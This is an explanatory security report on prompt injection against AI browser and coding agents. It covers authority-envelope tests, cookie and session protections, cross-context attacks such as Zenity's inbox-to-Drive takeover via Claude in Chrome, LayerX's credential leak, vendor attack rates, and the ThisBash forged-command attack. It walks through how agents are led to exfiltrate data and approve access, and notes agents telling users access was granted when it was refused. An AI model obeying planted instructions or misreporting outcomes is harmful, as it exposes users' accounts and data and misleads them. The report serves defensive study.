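The agents behaved much as before with the envelope in place. In all 70 attack runs, the agent sent the unauthorized request. Some agents tried again after being rejected, and the service rejected all 103 requests. The table gives the share of runs in which the action completed. Hossen tested the stated policy and ran the controls without a defense only with Claude Haiku 4.5 and the consent page.

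| Condition | No defense | Stated policy | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted note | 73 of 73 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 70 |
| Harmless note | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 73 |
| Task names the action | 19 of 19 | 9 of 10 | 73 of 73 |
| Task names a different account | not run | not run | 0 of 13 |

The controls are needed because a service that rejected everything would also score 0 of 70. The envelope has to be specific. If it had named only the program, the service would have accepted Claude Haiku 4.5's approvals for the wrong account (last row).

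Under this rule, the service would also reject a legitimate webhook address if the user had only told the agent to follow the guide. The user would then have to repeat the request with the address in it. The experiment doesn't measure how often this would annoy people, because every guide in the tests that listed an address listed the attacker's. The rule also makes delegating the job less useful, since a user who has to look up the address may as well paste it into the form.

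Someone also has to produce the envelope. Hossen either wrote it into the test configuration or used a program that recognized the two exact forms of task that authorized an action and returned an empty envelope for anything else. Developers don't word their requests in fixed forms, and a program that worked out envelopes from ordinary requests would make mistakes, either blocking something the user wanted or permitting something the user didn't. The test also compared the scope of access only with the service's own record of the request, not with the task. Hossen says a real envelope would have to name the scope as well, because the program asking for access chooses it.

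The largest obstacle is probably getting services to cooperate. A service would have to know that an agent is driving the session and receive the envelope through a channel that page text can't influence. Token could arrange this because it wrote both its application and the agent that works in it, and so could a company whose agents use its own internal tools. But a developer can't arrange it for a code-hosting site or an email provider. For webhooks, Hossen suggests running the same comparison in the agent's browser or in a proxy, which is possible because the request contains the whole address. This doesn't work for a consent page, because the details of the pending request are on the server. The envelope also protects only the pages that check it, so an agent could still do equivalent harm through a page that doesn't.

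Hossen's test server had no login step and never asked for a password or second factor before an approval. The experiment doesn't cover real services that ask for these or require an administrator's consent. Such a step would bring a person back into the decision, but the agent may already have influenced that person. In 49 of the 53 consent runs where the service rejected the approval, the agent's final answer told the user to approve the access request. In two others, it said the access had been granted. A user who trusted the agent's answer might well give the approval that the service had refused to accept from the agent. Hossen recommends that the user hear about the rejection directly from the service and treat the agent's summary as if it contained text from the page.

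For a coding agent, the envelope would cover only some of what can go wrong. The developer with the broken tooltip hasn't asked for any grants, so an empty envelope would be correct and wouldn't interfere with the work. But the agent also has a shell, and the same mismatch can occur there. The developer's account authorizes the command, while a web page may have supplied the name of the file to change or the package to install. Shell commands are harder to check against the task than consent grants, which have only three details to compare. A shell command can do almost anything, and a request like "find out why this test fails" names hardly any of the files and programs the agent will legitimately need.

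## Stealing a session and using it in place

In Hossen's tests, the agent approved access inside the user's own session, and the session cookie never left the browser. Acting through a user's live session like this, without copying anything, is session use in place. In session theft, an attacker copies a session credential, such as the cookie, and uses it from another computer. Browser makers have designed most cookie protections to prevent theft, so these protections do little about an agent that a developer has deliberately connected to a signed-in browser.

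### Two ways to act as the user

A stolen copy of a session cookie works until it expires or the service revokes it. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Steal Web Session Cookie* (2019), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, cookies often stay valid for a long time even when the application is not in use. They can also get a thief past some forms of multi-factor sign-in. Criminals can therefore resell stolen cookies. FIDO Alliance's *DBSC DPOP as complementary technologies to FIDO authentication* (2025) attributes their market value to the fact that they can be "lifted and shifted" to another machine.

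A service has some chance of noticing a stolen session, because requests with the same cookie start to arrive from a different place or browser. MITRE advises companies to look for impossible travel, such as a session that moves from Lisbon to Seoul in ten minutes, and to accept logins only from devices they trust.

An attacker who uses a session in place may never hold a credential. MITRE ATT&CK lists this as a separate technique, *Browser Session Hijacking* (2018), in which malware works through the victim's browser, inherits its cookies and certificates, and can reach a company's internal sites from there. This access can end as soon as the user closes the browser. Until then, the service receives requests that really do come from the user's usual device, network and browser.

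*OAuth 2.0 for Browser-Based Applications*, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) best-practice document by Parecki, De Ryck and Waite, analyzes a malicious script running in a web application's own page. It concludes that the service can't tell the script's requests from the application's, and that no security measure in the application can prevent this. It still ranks the attack below token theft, because the script never controls the token and must obey the restrictions on its page. For example, a company's admin server can refuse requests from scripts on the company's public site.

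That ranking fits an agent less well. A script is confined by its origin's rules, but an agent can open the admin site in a new tab and use it as the developer would. The script's access also looks like an intrusion to anyone who finds it, whereas the agent is supposed to act in the developer's sessions. A coding agent's browser connection may also stay open all day.

### What each cookie protection covers

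A server can mark a cookie HttpOnly, which *Cookies* (Bingler et al., 2026) defines as limiting the cookie to HTTP requests, so the browser leaves it out when a script asks for the page's cookies. The IETF approved the revised cookie specification, which contains this definition, as a Proposed Standard (*Protocol Action*). If an attacker gets a script into a webmail page, the script can't read the session cookie and send it away. But the browser still attaches the cookie to the script's requests (MDN, *Set-Cookie header*), so the script can fetch the inbox and read the reply. Parecki and colleagues describe the flag's benefit as stopping an attacker who controls the page from also taking the session itself. Each site decides whether to set the flag, and the flag doesn't restrict programs outside the page.

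Chrome encrypts stored cookies to protect them from those other programs. On Windows, it used to rely on a system service that protected cookies from other users of the computer but not from programs running as the same user. Google (2024) introduced App-Bound Encryption in Chrome 127 to protect against those programs as well. When Chrome encrypts a cookie, a separate service with system privileges writes Chrome's identity into the encrypted data. When a program requests decryption, the service checks the program's identity and refuses if it isn't Chrome.

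On Windows, App-Bound Encryption weakens the argument that a shell already gives an agent access to every signed-in site. A coding agent's commands run as the developer, and the old Windows protection didn't stop programs running as the logged-in user. With the new encryption, a command that opens the cookie file should get data it can't decrypt. Malware can still get around this by gaining system privileges or injecting code into Chrome, though Google expects security software to notice such behavior more easily. Google compares the new protection to the Keychain on macOS. On Linux, Chrome relies on the system's password wallet.

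Attackers got around this encryption through remote debugging, which led to the restriction in Chrome 136. A developer who uses the debugging switches must now give Chrome a separate data folder. Harris says this folder has its own encryption key, so a program that debugs this copy of Chrome can't decrypt the everyday profile's cookies. From Chrome 144, Google offers agents a connection to the everyday profile, but only with the developer's approval. The restriction therefore still works against a program that tries to connect silently, but it doesn't limit an agent that the developer has let in. Extensions such as Claude in Chrome don't use these switches.

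Google's agent tools also have an option to remove sensitive network headers before the agent sees them, but it is off by default. Because session cookies travel in headers, an agent that inspects a failing request during ordinary debugging could end up with a working credential in its prompt, making theft possible. In August 2026, the security company SpecterOps showed that an attacker with code already running on a Windows machine can also use live sessions without any browser flaw, according to The Hacker News' *Chrome DevTools Technique Enables Authenticated Session Hijacking in Live Windows Browsers*.

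Device-bound session credentials start from the assumption that thieves will sometimes get the cookie. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, write that no software alone can reliably prevent this on any operating system. Their method works as follows:

1. When the user signs in, Chrome creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one in the computer's security chip, which doesn't let anyone export it.
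2. The site issues a cookie that lasts only a short time.
3. When the cookie expires, Chrome has to prove to the site that it holds the private key before it gets a new one.

If the cookie lasts ten minutes, for example, a thief can use a stolen copy for at most ten minutes instead of weeks. Google reports a significant drop in session theft for protected sessions but gives no figure.

W3C's draft standard, *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), lists among its non-goals preventing temporary access by an attacker who is on the user's device. The private key stays in the chip, but any program running as the user can probably still have the chip sign with it. The standard is meant to force malware to act locally, where defenders have a better chance of catching it, but an agent in the developer's browser already acts locally and has permission to do so.

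Device-bound sessions are still spreading. The W3C published its first working draft in August 2025, an early stage that doesn't imply endorsement. Google's announcements differ on whether the feature reached Windows in Chrome 145 (Rubery, *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*) or Chrome 146. According to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026), it has been on by default for Google accounts in Chrome on Windows since 28 May 2026, and administrators can't turn it off. Helme, in *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*, describes a gradual rollout on Macs from Chrome 147, with some users held back as a control group. Sites other than Google's have to add support themselves. Report URI, the service Helme works on, had offered it to 10% of its users. If the browser lacks support, the session falls back to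 an ordinary cookie.

| Protection | What it blocks | Does it help when the agent acts in the live session? |
|---|---|---|
| HttpOnly | Page scripts reading the cookie | No. The browser attaches the cookie to the agent's requests |
| App-Bound Encryption | Other programs decrypting stored cookies on Windows | No. Chrome decrypts the cookie for its own requests |
| Remote debugging limits | Silent connections to the everyday profile | Only until the developer approves a connection or installs an extension |
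| Device-bound sessions | Lasting use of a copied cookie on another machine | Not with the action itself. A cookie the agent leaks soon stops working |

### How a brief action becomes lasting access

An attacker who uses a session in place for a few minutes can set up access that continues after the browser is closed. For example, a consent grant or webhook like those in Hossen's tests lets an outsider keep receiving data after the agent has finished.

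An attacker can also obtain new tokens. Many web applications use OAuth access tokens, which typically last minutes or hours, and refresh tokens for obtaining more, which can last for days. Parecki and colleagues explain that a malicious script in the application's page can have the sign-in server issue new tokens without using the existing ones, since the user is still signed in to that server. Shortening the life of the old tokens doesn't help, because the new ones are independent of them. Binding tokens to a key doesn't help either, because the attacker can bind the new ones to their own key. The server could prevent this by requiring the user to do something every time it issues tokens, but Parecki and colleagues reject that as impractical because it would interfere with single sign-on and with applications that fetch tokens when a page first loads.

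Device-bound sessions have a similar gap. Most sign-in providers don't ask for a password again if the user is already signed in. The W3C draft warns that malware with brief access to a computer could use the existing sign-in to log in to another site and bind the new session to a key that the malware created and can copy elsewhere. The proposed remedy is for that site to require the key from the provider's original session, which existed before the malware arrived. Ackerman and colleagues list this among the improvements still under development.

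A coding agent can create lasting access even when no attacker is involved. Suppose a developer asks it to get a command-line tool working with a code-hosting site. The agent opens the site in the signed-in browser, creates an access token and saves it in a settings file. The developer now has a credential on disk that later commands can read and that may remain valid long after the browser session ends. With only a browser or only a shell, the agent would have needed the developer to do part of this.

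The mailbox is the most general route to lasting access. Many services let users reset a password or sign in with a code or link sent by email, so anyone who can read the mailbox can pass as the user. If one of the 12 signed-in sites is an inbox, the earlier count of paths between them is too low, because the agent can also help someone reach accounts that the developer isn't signed in to.

Device binding doesn't prevent this, because the attacker creates a new session instead of copying one. They sign in on their own computer with a code from the mailbox, and the service binds the session to that computer. The login does come from an unfamiliar device, so a company that admits only trusted devices could refuse it. But an emailed warning would arrive in the mailbox the attacker is already reading.

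### Zenity's test of Claude in Chrome

*Claude in Chrome*, published by the security company Zenity in August 2026, describes a laboratory demonstration of this route. The researchers sent an email with hidden instructions to a Gmail account that stood in for a victim's. The user then asked Claude, through Anthropic's browser extension, to summarize recent emails. Claude followed the hidden instructions and ran the researchers' script in the signed-in browser. It also produced the summary, so the user had no obvious reason to suspect anything.

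The script sent the contents of the inbox to the researchers' server. It also gave an account the researchers controlled edit access to every file in the user's Google Drive. Zenity notes that this access remains even if the user changes their password, revokes all sessions and resets two-factor sign-in. To end it, the user would have to find and remove the sharing permissions.

With access to the mailbox, the researchers took over the user's Slack, X and Claude.ai accounts. Each service emailed the user a code or link, which the script passed on. The Slack account contained the user's full message history. The Claude.ai account gave access to earlier chats, uploaded files and any services the user had connected to it, such as a calendar.

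Claude in Chrome has a mode in which the agent asks before acting, but the tool that runs scripts in pages didn't need approval for each site, so the script ran in that mode too. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes the attack as needing no click, which is accurate for the Slack takeover. In the Drive test, however, the user approved a plan that looked reasonable and covered both email and Drive.

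Zenity reported the script execution to Anthropic through HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports, on 27 December 2025, and reported the account takeovers on 12 January 2026. HackerOne closed the second report as a duplicate the next day. On 27 January the first report was closed as "informative", a label for reports that don't call for a fix, and Anthropic said the second was ineligible for its disclosure program. Zenity wrote in August that the risks persisted. SecurityWeek also described the findings as unpatched, in an article that includes no comment from Anthropic.

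Anthropic may regard this as a known limitation of browser agents, since it tells users that its safeguards can't remove the risk of prompt injection. Zenity partly agrees, blaming the combination of untrusted content and powerful browser tools rather than a single bug. But letting the script tool run without approval for each site was a design choice, which a vendor can change without solving prompt injection.

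Zenity's test shows that the attack is possible, but the researchers give no success rate and report no attacks on real users. Zenity also sells security for AI agents and, according to CTech, had just announced $125 million in new funding. Anthropic's August results suggest that newer models would fall for such an email less often, although those tests covered Claude Code and Codex, not the browser extension. The steps after the email don't depend much on the model, because once a script is running in the signed-in mailbox, however it got there, the services accept the codes it finds as proof of identity.

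### Asking the user to sign in again

An obvious reply is that services should authenticate the user again before any important action. Walton (2025) raised this with the W3C group working on device-bound sessions, asking why a site wouldn't demand another factor, such as a one-time code or a press of a hardware key, before a money transfer.

Requiring a further check before sensitive actions helps against use in place, where the cookie protections mostly don't. The agent can't press a hardware key that needs a physical touch, or read a code on a phone that isn't connected to the computer. If a site asks for one of these before it changes a password, creates a token or adds a new device, planted text can't complete the action alone. The attacker is then limited to what the session permits without a further check, and the access is more likely to end with the session.

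Re-authentication works when the proof is somewhere the agent can't read or operate. In Zenity's test, Slack, X and Claude.ai did ask for proof, but the proof came from the mailbox. A code sent by email adds no protection when the agent can read the email. A code sent by text message may be little better if the developer reads messages in a browser tab, and a password prompt is weak if the browser fills in the password.

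Services also have to decide which actions are sensitive. They are likely to protect payments and password changes, but users would soon give up if they had to touch a security key to read each email or share each document. Zenity's script read the inbox and shared the Drive files within the existing session. For a developer, the damaging action might be posting a private log in a public issue, which a code-hosting site has no particular reason to treat as sensitive.

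Even a hardware key usually confirms only that the user is present and on the right site, not whether the user or the agent chose the action. Claude in Chrome hands control back to the user at a login page, so developers will get used to signing in partway through an agent's task and then letting it continue. If planted text has led the agent to a page for creating a token, a developer who trusts the agent may well touch the key. If the service then treats the session as freshly verified for a while, the agent can use that period too.

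The developer can give the agent a browser profile that isn't signed in to email, which avoids the mailbox problem without waiting for services to change. The agent doesn't need an inbox to fix the tooltip on the staging dashboard. If the dashboard sends a sign-in link by email, the developer can open the link and give the agent access only to the dashboard.

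## Prompt injection that crosses from one context to another

A browser profile without an inbox gives an attacker fewer targets, but text on any site the agent visits can still change what it does elsewhere. In a cross-context prompt injection, text from one context, such as a website, a repository or the local shell, causes the agent to act in another.

Many prompt injections stay within the site where they start. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reply to a GitHub issue, where text in the issue gets the agent to click a link on the same page instead. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a worse example on Instagram. The researchers sent a direct message that led an agent to collect contact names or pieces of other conversations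 when the user asked for a summary. The agent could then send these out through Instagram's own chat, so the whole attack could happen inside one site.

An injection that stays within one site can only reach what the user has on that site. One that crosses contexts lets the attacker plant text on whichever site is easiest to write to and act on another where the user has something valuable. Both sites have little sign of an attack, because the one with the planted text gets an ordinary visit and the other gets an ordinary request from a signed-in user. Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome started within a single mailbox and became a cross-context attack when it reached Google Drive, Slack and the user's other accounts.

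### Where the text starts and where the action lands

An agent with combined privileges can carry an injection from one website to another, from a website to the developer's shell or files, or from a repository to a signed-in site. Researchers have published cases of all three.

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) had an agent in OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser pass one site's content to another, crossing a boundary that the same-origin policy normally enforces.

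The November 2025 attack on Google's Antigravity reached the developer's shell and project files from a web page. Browsers run pages in a sandbox that keeps their code away from the rest of the computer. The sandbox didn't stop this attack because the page supplied only text and the agent ran the commands itself.

Trail of Bits' researchers put a prompt injection in a GitHub gist, a text snippet that anyone can publish. When the user asked for a summary of the gist, the agent opened an unrelated service where the user was logged in, read personal data and leaked it through a web request. The browsers let a stranger's text affect the user's session on the other service because they attached the user's cookies to the agent's requests. Trail of Bits doesn't name the products because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure. This attack went from one website to another, but a coding agent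 also reads repositories from disk, and the browser never sees that text.

### Why the same-origin policy doesn't apply

The same-origin policy only checks scripts that request another page's data, so it doesn't stop an agent that reads one page and types into another. This gap does little harm when people copy text by hand, because they know what they are moving and where, but an agent may copy private data that nobody decided to share.

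Wang and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how often this happens. The agent first does a task that involves private data on one page, such as an online bank or an HR portal. It then visits a page on another origin, such as a GitHub issue or a Reddit thread, that contains a planted request for the data. The researchers used synthetic pages and counted a leak only if the agent wrote out exactly the requested data. With hand-written planted text, ChatGPT Atlas leaked in 99 of 150 runs. Perplexity's Comet browser leaked in 92 of 150 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

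In these runs, the agent didn't have to fetch the data, because it was already in the prompt from the earlier task. A coding agent that works for hundreds of rounds in one session may accumulate a lot of such data in its prompt.

An agent can leak data between sites without an attacker. When one page embedded another from a different origin, and the user asked the agent to type a summary of the whole page into a text box on that page, the agent copied the embedded page's data into the box every time, though a user might say this is what they asked for. Wang and colleagues saw no leaks when the agent visited the two pages separately and nobody had planted any text. A site may also learn private information without the agent copying it. *AgentTell* (2026) tested six models in 9,760 sessions and found that a site can infer a user's private information on another site from the choices an agent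 makes during an ordinary task.

### Seven browsers at the University of Washington

Roesner and Kohlbrenner studied what protects the user if an injection succeeds. In January and February 2026 they tested seven products: Brave's Leo, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, Edge with Copilot, Firefox's AI Mode and Comet. They built test websites, asked the agents about them, and recorded what each agent read and did. They used only simple injections because other researchers had already published many sophisticated ones.

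Four of the seven (Atlas in its Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude and Comet) let the agent read a page from one origin embedded in a page from another, as an ad often is. All four could also type into pages. An attacker who wants to move data between origins needs the agent to have both abilities and to follow an injection.

The researchers had all of this for Atlas. In one demonstration, the outer page obtained content from the page embedded in it, and in another, the embedded page obtained content from the outer page. The second attack is probably more dangerous in practice, because sites with sensitive data generally don't expose it when another site embeds them, but many of them embed other companies' ads.

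Claude, Comet and Chrome with Gemini met the same conditions, but their agents refused the simple planted instructions. Roesner and Kohlbrenner caution that a better-written injection might still succeed. They argue that the same-origin policy in these products is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. Claude worried them most because it is an extension with permission to access every site and could run JavaScript in any page or embedded frame. They had it do so across origins by asking it directly, not through an injection. Claude and Atlas's Agent Mode could also read passwords that the page displayed as dots.

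The other products were safer because a successful injection could do less. Firefox sends its agent only the text of the outer page, in a fixed prompt that the user can see, and the agent can't act on the page. Copilot in Edge read tabs from different sites without asking, but it couldn't type or click, so an injection could distort its answers but not make it send anything through a page. These limits also make the agents much less useful. Trail of Bits describes a similar trade-off. Its most direct remedy is to run the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's logins, which it concedes removes much of the appeal.

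The researchers often couldn't tell whether an agent was unable to do something or unwilling. The difference matters because a better injection may change what a model is willing to do but can't give it an ability it lacks. Vendors also change what their products can do, and Gemini gained the ability to type into pages during the study. Callahan reported in Forkast that by August Zenity had used text on web pages to compromise five browser agents, including Copilot in Edge, so the February results may no longer describe Copilot.

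Brave, Google and Microsoft responded constructively to the findings. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a complete prompt injection attack, although the paper is about how much an injection can do once it works. The University of Washington later said that Perplexity had declined the report too and that Anthropic and Firefox hadn't responded.

### LayerX's test with a signed-in code host

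In June 2026 the browser security company LayerX described a test in which the user asks an agent to solve a puzzle on a web page. The page presents everything as a game with its own rules, and one move sends the agent to the user's work repository on GitHub, where it copies server login credentials and gives them to the attacker. LayerX used a harmless test file. All six agents it tested followed the page's instructions: Atlas, Comet, the Claude extension, and three smaller browsers called Fellou, Genspark and Sigma.

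The agent went to GitHub itself, with the user's login, so the same-origin policy did not apply. The attack was possible because the agent had access, by design, to every signed-in site during a task that needed none of them. LayerX recommends that agents ask before reading from a signed-in account and that users be able to limit what an agent can access.

LayerX reported the problem to the other vendors in October 2025 and to Anthropic in January 2026. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that OpenAI fixed it, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the three smaller companies never answered. Anthropic attempted a fix, which LayerX says failed. LayerX doesn't say how many times it ran the attack, so its result doesn't show how often the attack would work. LayerX also sells products meant to reduce this kind of risk.

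### The rates that vendors publish

Vendors report much lower attack success rates than these tests might suggest. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. For coding agents, Digital Applied (2026) gives success rates of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8 for an adaptive attacker with 200 attempts at each scenario.

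OpenAI's figures from August 2026 separate attempts by a user to override the model's rules from attacks that use text hidden in something the agent reads. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports a rate of about 0.05% for user attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, and between 2.94% and 3.77% for hidden text across the three GPT-5.6 models. The hidden-text figures are the relevant ones for cross-context attacks. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues provides an outside measurement of Google's models, but of a different kind, because it tested Gemini inside Perplexity's browser without Google's own safeguards.

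| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding agent, adaptive attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Hidden text in OpenAI's test environments, average over attempts | 3.77% |
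| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Comet | Wang and colleagues' leak test, 150 runs | 67% |

Both companies have since released stronger models. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review of OpenAI's September model, describes it as more robust to prompt injection than Sol, which, according to the review, did much worse than Anthropic's models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November.

The rows don't form a ranking, because each test had its own attacks, its own tasks and its own number of attempts. The number of attempts alone can change the result completely. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

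1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If attempts were independent, an attacker with 20 attempts at Sol's rate of 3.77% would have about a 54% chance of success. Real attempts aren't independent. VentureBeat reports that one attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen, succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If attempts were independent, success would be almost certain within 25 attempts, but the rate after 200 was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Some scenarios apparently resisted every attempt. Assuming independence therefore probably overstates the danger of repeated attacks, but the rate for one attempt greatly understates it.

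Test designs also change between models. Opus 4.6 had an attack success rate of 0% in a coding test with 200 attempts, while the later Opus 4.8 had a rate of 2.09%. The increase was probably due more to Anthropic's attackers improving than to the model getting worse.

### Attackers who adapt

A test with a fixed set of attacks is also misleading because it reports the average probability that those attacks succeed against a particular agent. An attacker can plant text from outside the set and needs only one text that is likely to succeed. Even if the test's average is zero, a text outside the set could work nearly every time.

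*The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, showed how large this gap can be. The researchers tested 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules). Most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defense, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The paper first came out in October 2025 and appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. It predates every model in the table, so the 90% figure doesn't carry over to them, but its criticism of testing defenses against a fixed set of attacks still applies.

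He, Wang and colleagues attribute such collapses to defenses that learn to recognize particular attack patterns instead of judging whether an instruction relates to the user's task, and to developers training models on adversarial examples made from only a few templates.

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows the effect of revising the attack text with everything else held constant. They tested BrowserOS, an open-source browser with an agent, using GPT-5.4 and Reddit pages. With hand-written text, the agent leaked data in an average of 20% of runs across the ten kinds of private page. When software revised the text according to how the agent responded, the average rose to 54%. For data from an HR portal, it rose from 3% to 49%, so testing only the hand-written attacks would have made the agent seem nearly safe there.

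Anthropic and OpenAI know about this problem and test with attackers that adapt. OpenAI trained its automated attacker, GPT-Red, through self-play. The companies' figures are therefore better evidence than results from a fixed test, but they measure only how well each vendor's own attacker did in a limited number of attempts, and an outside attacker with a new idea might do better.

A perfect score on the 129 browser scenarios is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, which leaves more uncertainty than Anthropic's 720 attempts did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar caution about its alignment tests, that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

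### How low a rate is low enough

One view is that better training will make the problem negligible, and the trend supports this. In November 2025, Anthropic described prompt injection as far from solved. An adaptive attacker then succeeded against its browser extension about 1% of the time, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as a meaningful risk. The following month, OpenAI warned that such attacks on Atlas were unlikely to disappear soon, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025). Opus 5's later results are much better than those warnings suggested. If rates keep falling at this pace, a developer may soon be more likely to lose a credential through their own carelessness than through an agent.

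The opposing view is that any nonzero success rate is unacceptable once the agent has the user's sessions. Roesner and Kohlbrenner come close to this view in advising people to avoid agentic browsers for now, and Kohlbrenner told the university that "Browser agents aren't ready for the public". An attacker can reuse planted text with very little effort. If 10,000 developers' agents read the same text and it works 0.41% of the time, it affects 41 developers. Some of the damage, such as a leaked customer list, can't be undone.

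Taken literally, this would also rule out giving employees email accounts, which companies do even though people fall for phishing emails at rates well above zero. The best reply is that employees are fooled one at a time and for different reasons, while every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. A text that fools one developer's agent will probably fool many others until the vendor notices. The vendor can also fix every copy at once, as OpenAI did after LayerX's report. But five months after reporting the problem to Anthropic, LayerX was still calling its fix a failure.

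Neither view is right about the rate alone, because what a developer stands to lose also depends on what the agent reads and can reach. Roughly,

expected loss = n × p × L,

where n is how often the agent meets hostile text, p is the chance that it follows it, and L is the damage if it does. Better training lowers p. The developer has a good deal of control over n and L. An agent signed in only to the staging dashboard reads text that mostly comes from colleagues, and it could leak little beyond what the dashboard contains. The same model signed in to all 12 sites meets text from anyone who can send a message or file an issue, and could do far more harm with it. A success rate of 0.41% might be perfectly tolerable for the first agent and reckless for the second.

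The developer also knows L much better than p, because a vendor's estimate of p can become obsolete as soon as someone finds a better attack. A limit outside the model, such as Chrome's restrictions on which origins an agent may use, doesn't depend on the model recognizing the attack. The tests in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, 2026) are consistent with such limits being harder for an adaptive attacker to beat, but they don't establish it.

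## Commands that arrive through a trusted channel

Limits outside the model usually treat instructions that appear to come from the user as genuine. In 2026, security researchers published several attacks in which a web page or browser extension sent an agent a command or pressed an approval button, and the product treated this as the user's own action.

In a prompt injection, the attacker's text arrives inside an email or a web page, and the harness passes it to the model as part of that content. A well-trained model can refuse to follow instructions in it. A forged command arrives through the same channel as the user's own messages. Even a model that never followed instructions on a web page would still carry out the command, because it looks like an ordinary request from the user. The 720 failed attempts in Anthropic's August results were all prompt injections, so they aren't evidence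 that its products resist forged commands.

Defenses that compare an agent's actions with the user's request, such as Hossen's authority envelope, have the same weakness. If an attacker writes the task, the envelope contains whatever the attacker wants.

### What a signed-in session proves

In *ThisBash Escape*, Gal Weizman, a researcher at the security company Forever Security, argues that a signed-in web session isn't in itself evidence that the user ordered a command on their machine, since a program in the browser can send requests with the same cookie.

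Browser extensions make this a practical problem. An extension is a small program that a user adds to the browser, such as an ad blocker, and many can run scripts in the pages the user visits. When an extension runs a script as part of a page on claude.ai, Anthropic's website for Claude, that script has the same origin as the page, so the same-origin policy doesn't separate the two. A product that checks only whether a message comes from claude.ai will accept the extension's messages too.

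Most website operators accept this risk. An extension that can control a webmail page can read and send the user's email, which Weizman agrees is already a serious compromise, but the damage is limited to the user's web accounts. A website that can send commands to a coding agent is more dangerous because whoever controls its page can use the agent to reach the files and programs on the user's computer.

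Giving the agent fewer logins doesn't remove this risk. Suppose the developer with the broken tooltip gives the agent a separate profile that is signed in only to the staging dashboard, but sends it instructions from claude.ai in their everyday browser. A malicious extension in that browser could command the agent without access to the agent's profile. The earlier count of paths omitted this one because it covered only the sites the agent uses, not the site that controls it.

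### ThisBash

Weizman's example was Dispatch, a feature that lets a user message Claude from a phone and have it work on their desktop computer. Dispatch also accepted commands from an ordinary signed-in session on claude.ai, although the website showed no link to the feature. An extension that could run scripts on claude.ai could therefore send commands to the agent on the desktop. In the test, Claude installed a software package that opened the Calculator app, a harmless stand-in for an attacker's program. Forever Security calls the attack ThisBash.

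According to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026), the attack required the user to be signed in to both claude.ai and the Claude desktop app, with Dispatch turned on, the computer awake and the app open. The attacker could use an extension that was malicious from the start, compromise an update to a legitimate extension, or exploit a flaw in one.

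Claude hesitated to install the unfamiliar package, but the extension controlled the user's side of the conversation and could reassure Claude in the user's name. Although a model can judge whether a request seems sensible, it can't tell from the text who sent it.

The approval prompts failed for a similar reason. Anthropic says that Dispatch forwards permission prompts to the user and denies any request left unanswered for ten minutes. This protects a user who is away from the computer only if nobody else can answer the prompts. In Weizman's test, the prompts appeared in the web page that the extension controlled, and the extension approved them.

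Anthropic's help page for Dispatch, *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork*, warns that instructions from a phone can trigger real actions on a computer, and tells users to "Trust every app and service in the chain". This is sensible advice, but the page presents Dispatch as something users reach from the phone and desktop apps, so they would probably check those two and have little reason to think of their browser extensions.

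Because Dispatch connects devices, the extension and the agent could be on different computers. Weizman describes how, if an employee signs in to a personal Claude account on a work laptop, an extension on their home computer could run commands on the laptop. Forever Security says it has seen personal accounts with cross-device Dispatch turned on at its customers' workplaces. But it ran its test on a single computer and reports no real attacks.

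Forever Security reported the flaw to Anthropic on 14 May 2026. Five days later, Anthropic accepted the report as valid but closed it as a duplicate of a problem it had already found. On 13 October it told the researchers that it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of that month. At the end of October, existing users could still continue "for now", according to the help page. Anthropic emailed users on 30 November to say that it would switch Dispatch off in stages from 7 December, according to *Anthropic tue Claude Dispatch, son agent piloté depuis le smartphone* (Baba Aissa, 2026). The flaw will have remained in a live product for more than six months after Anthropic accepted the report.

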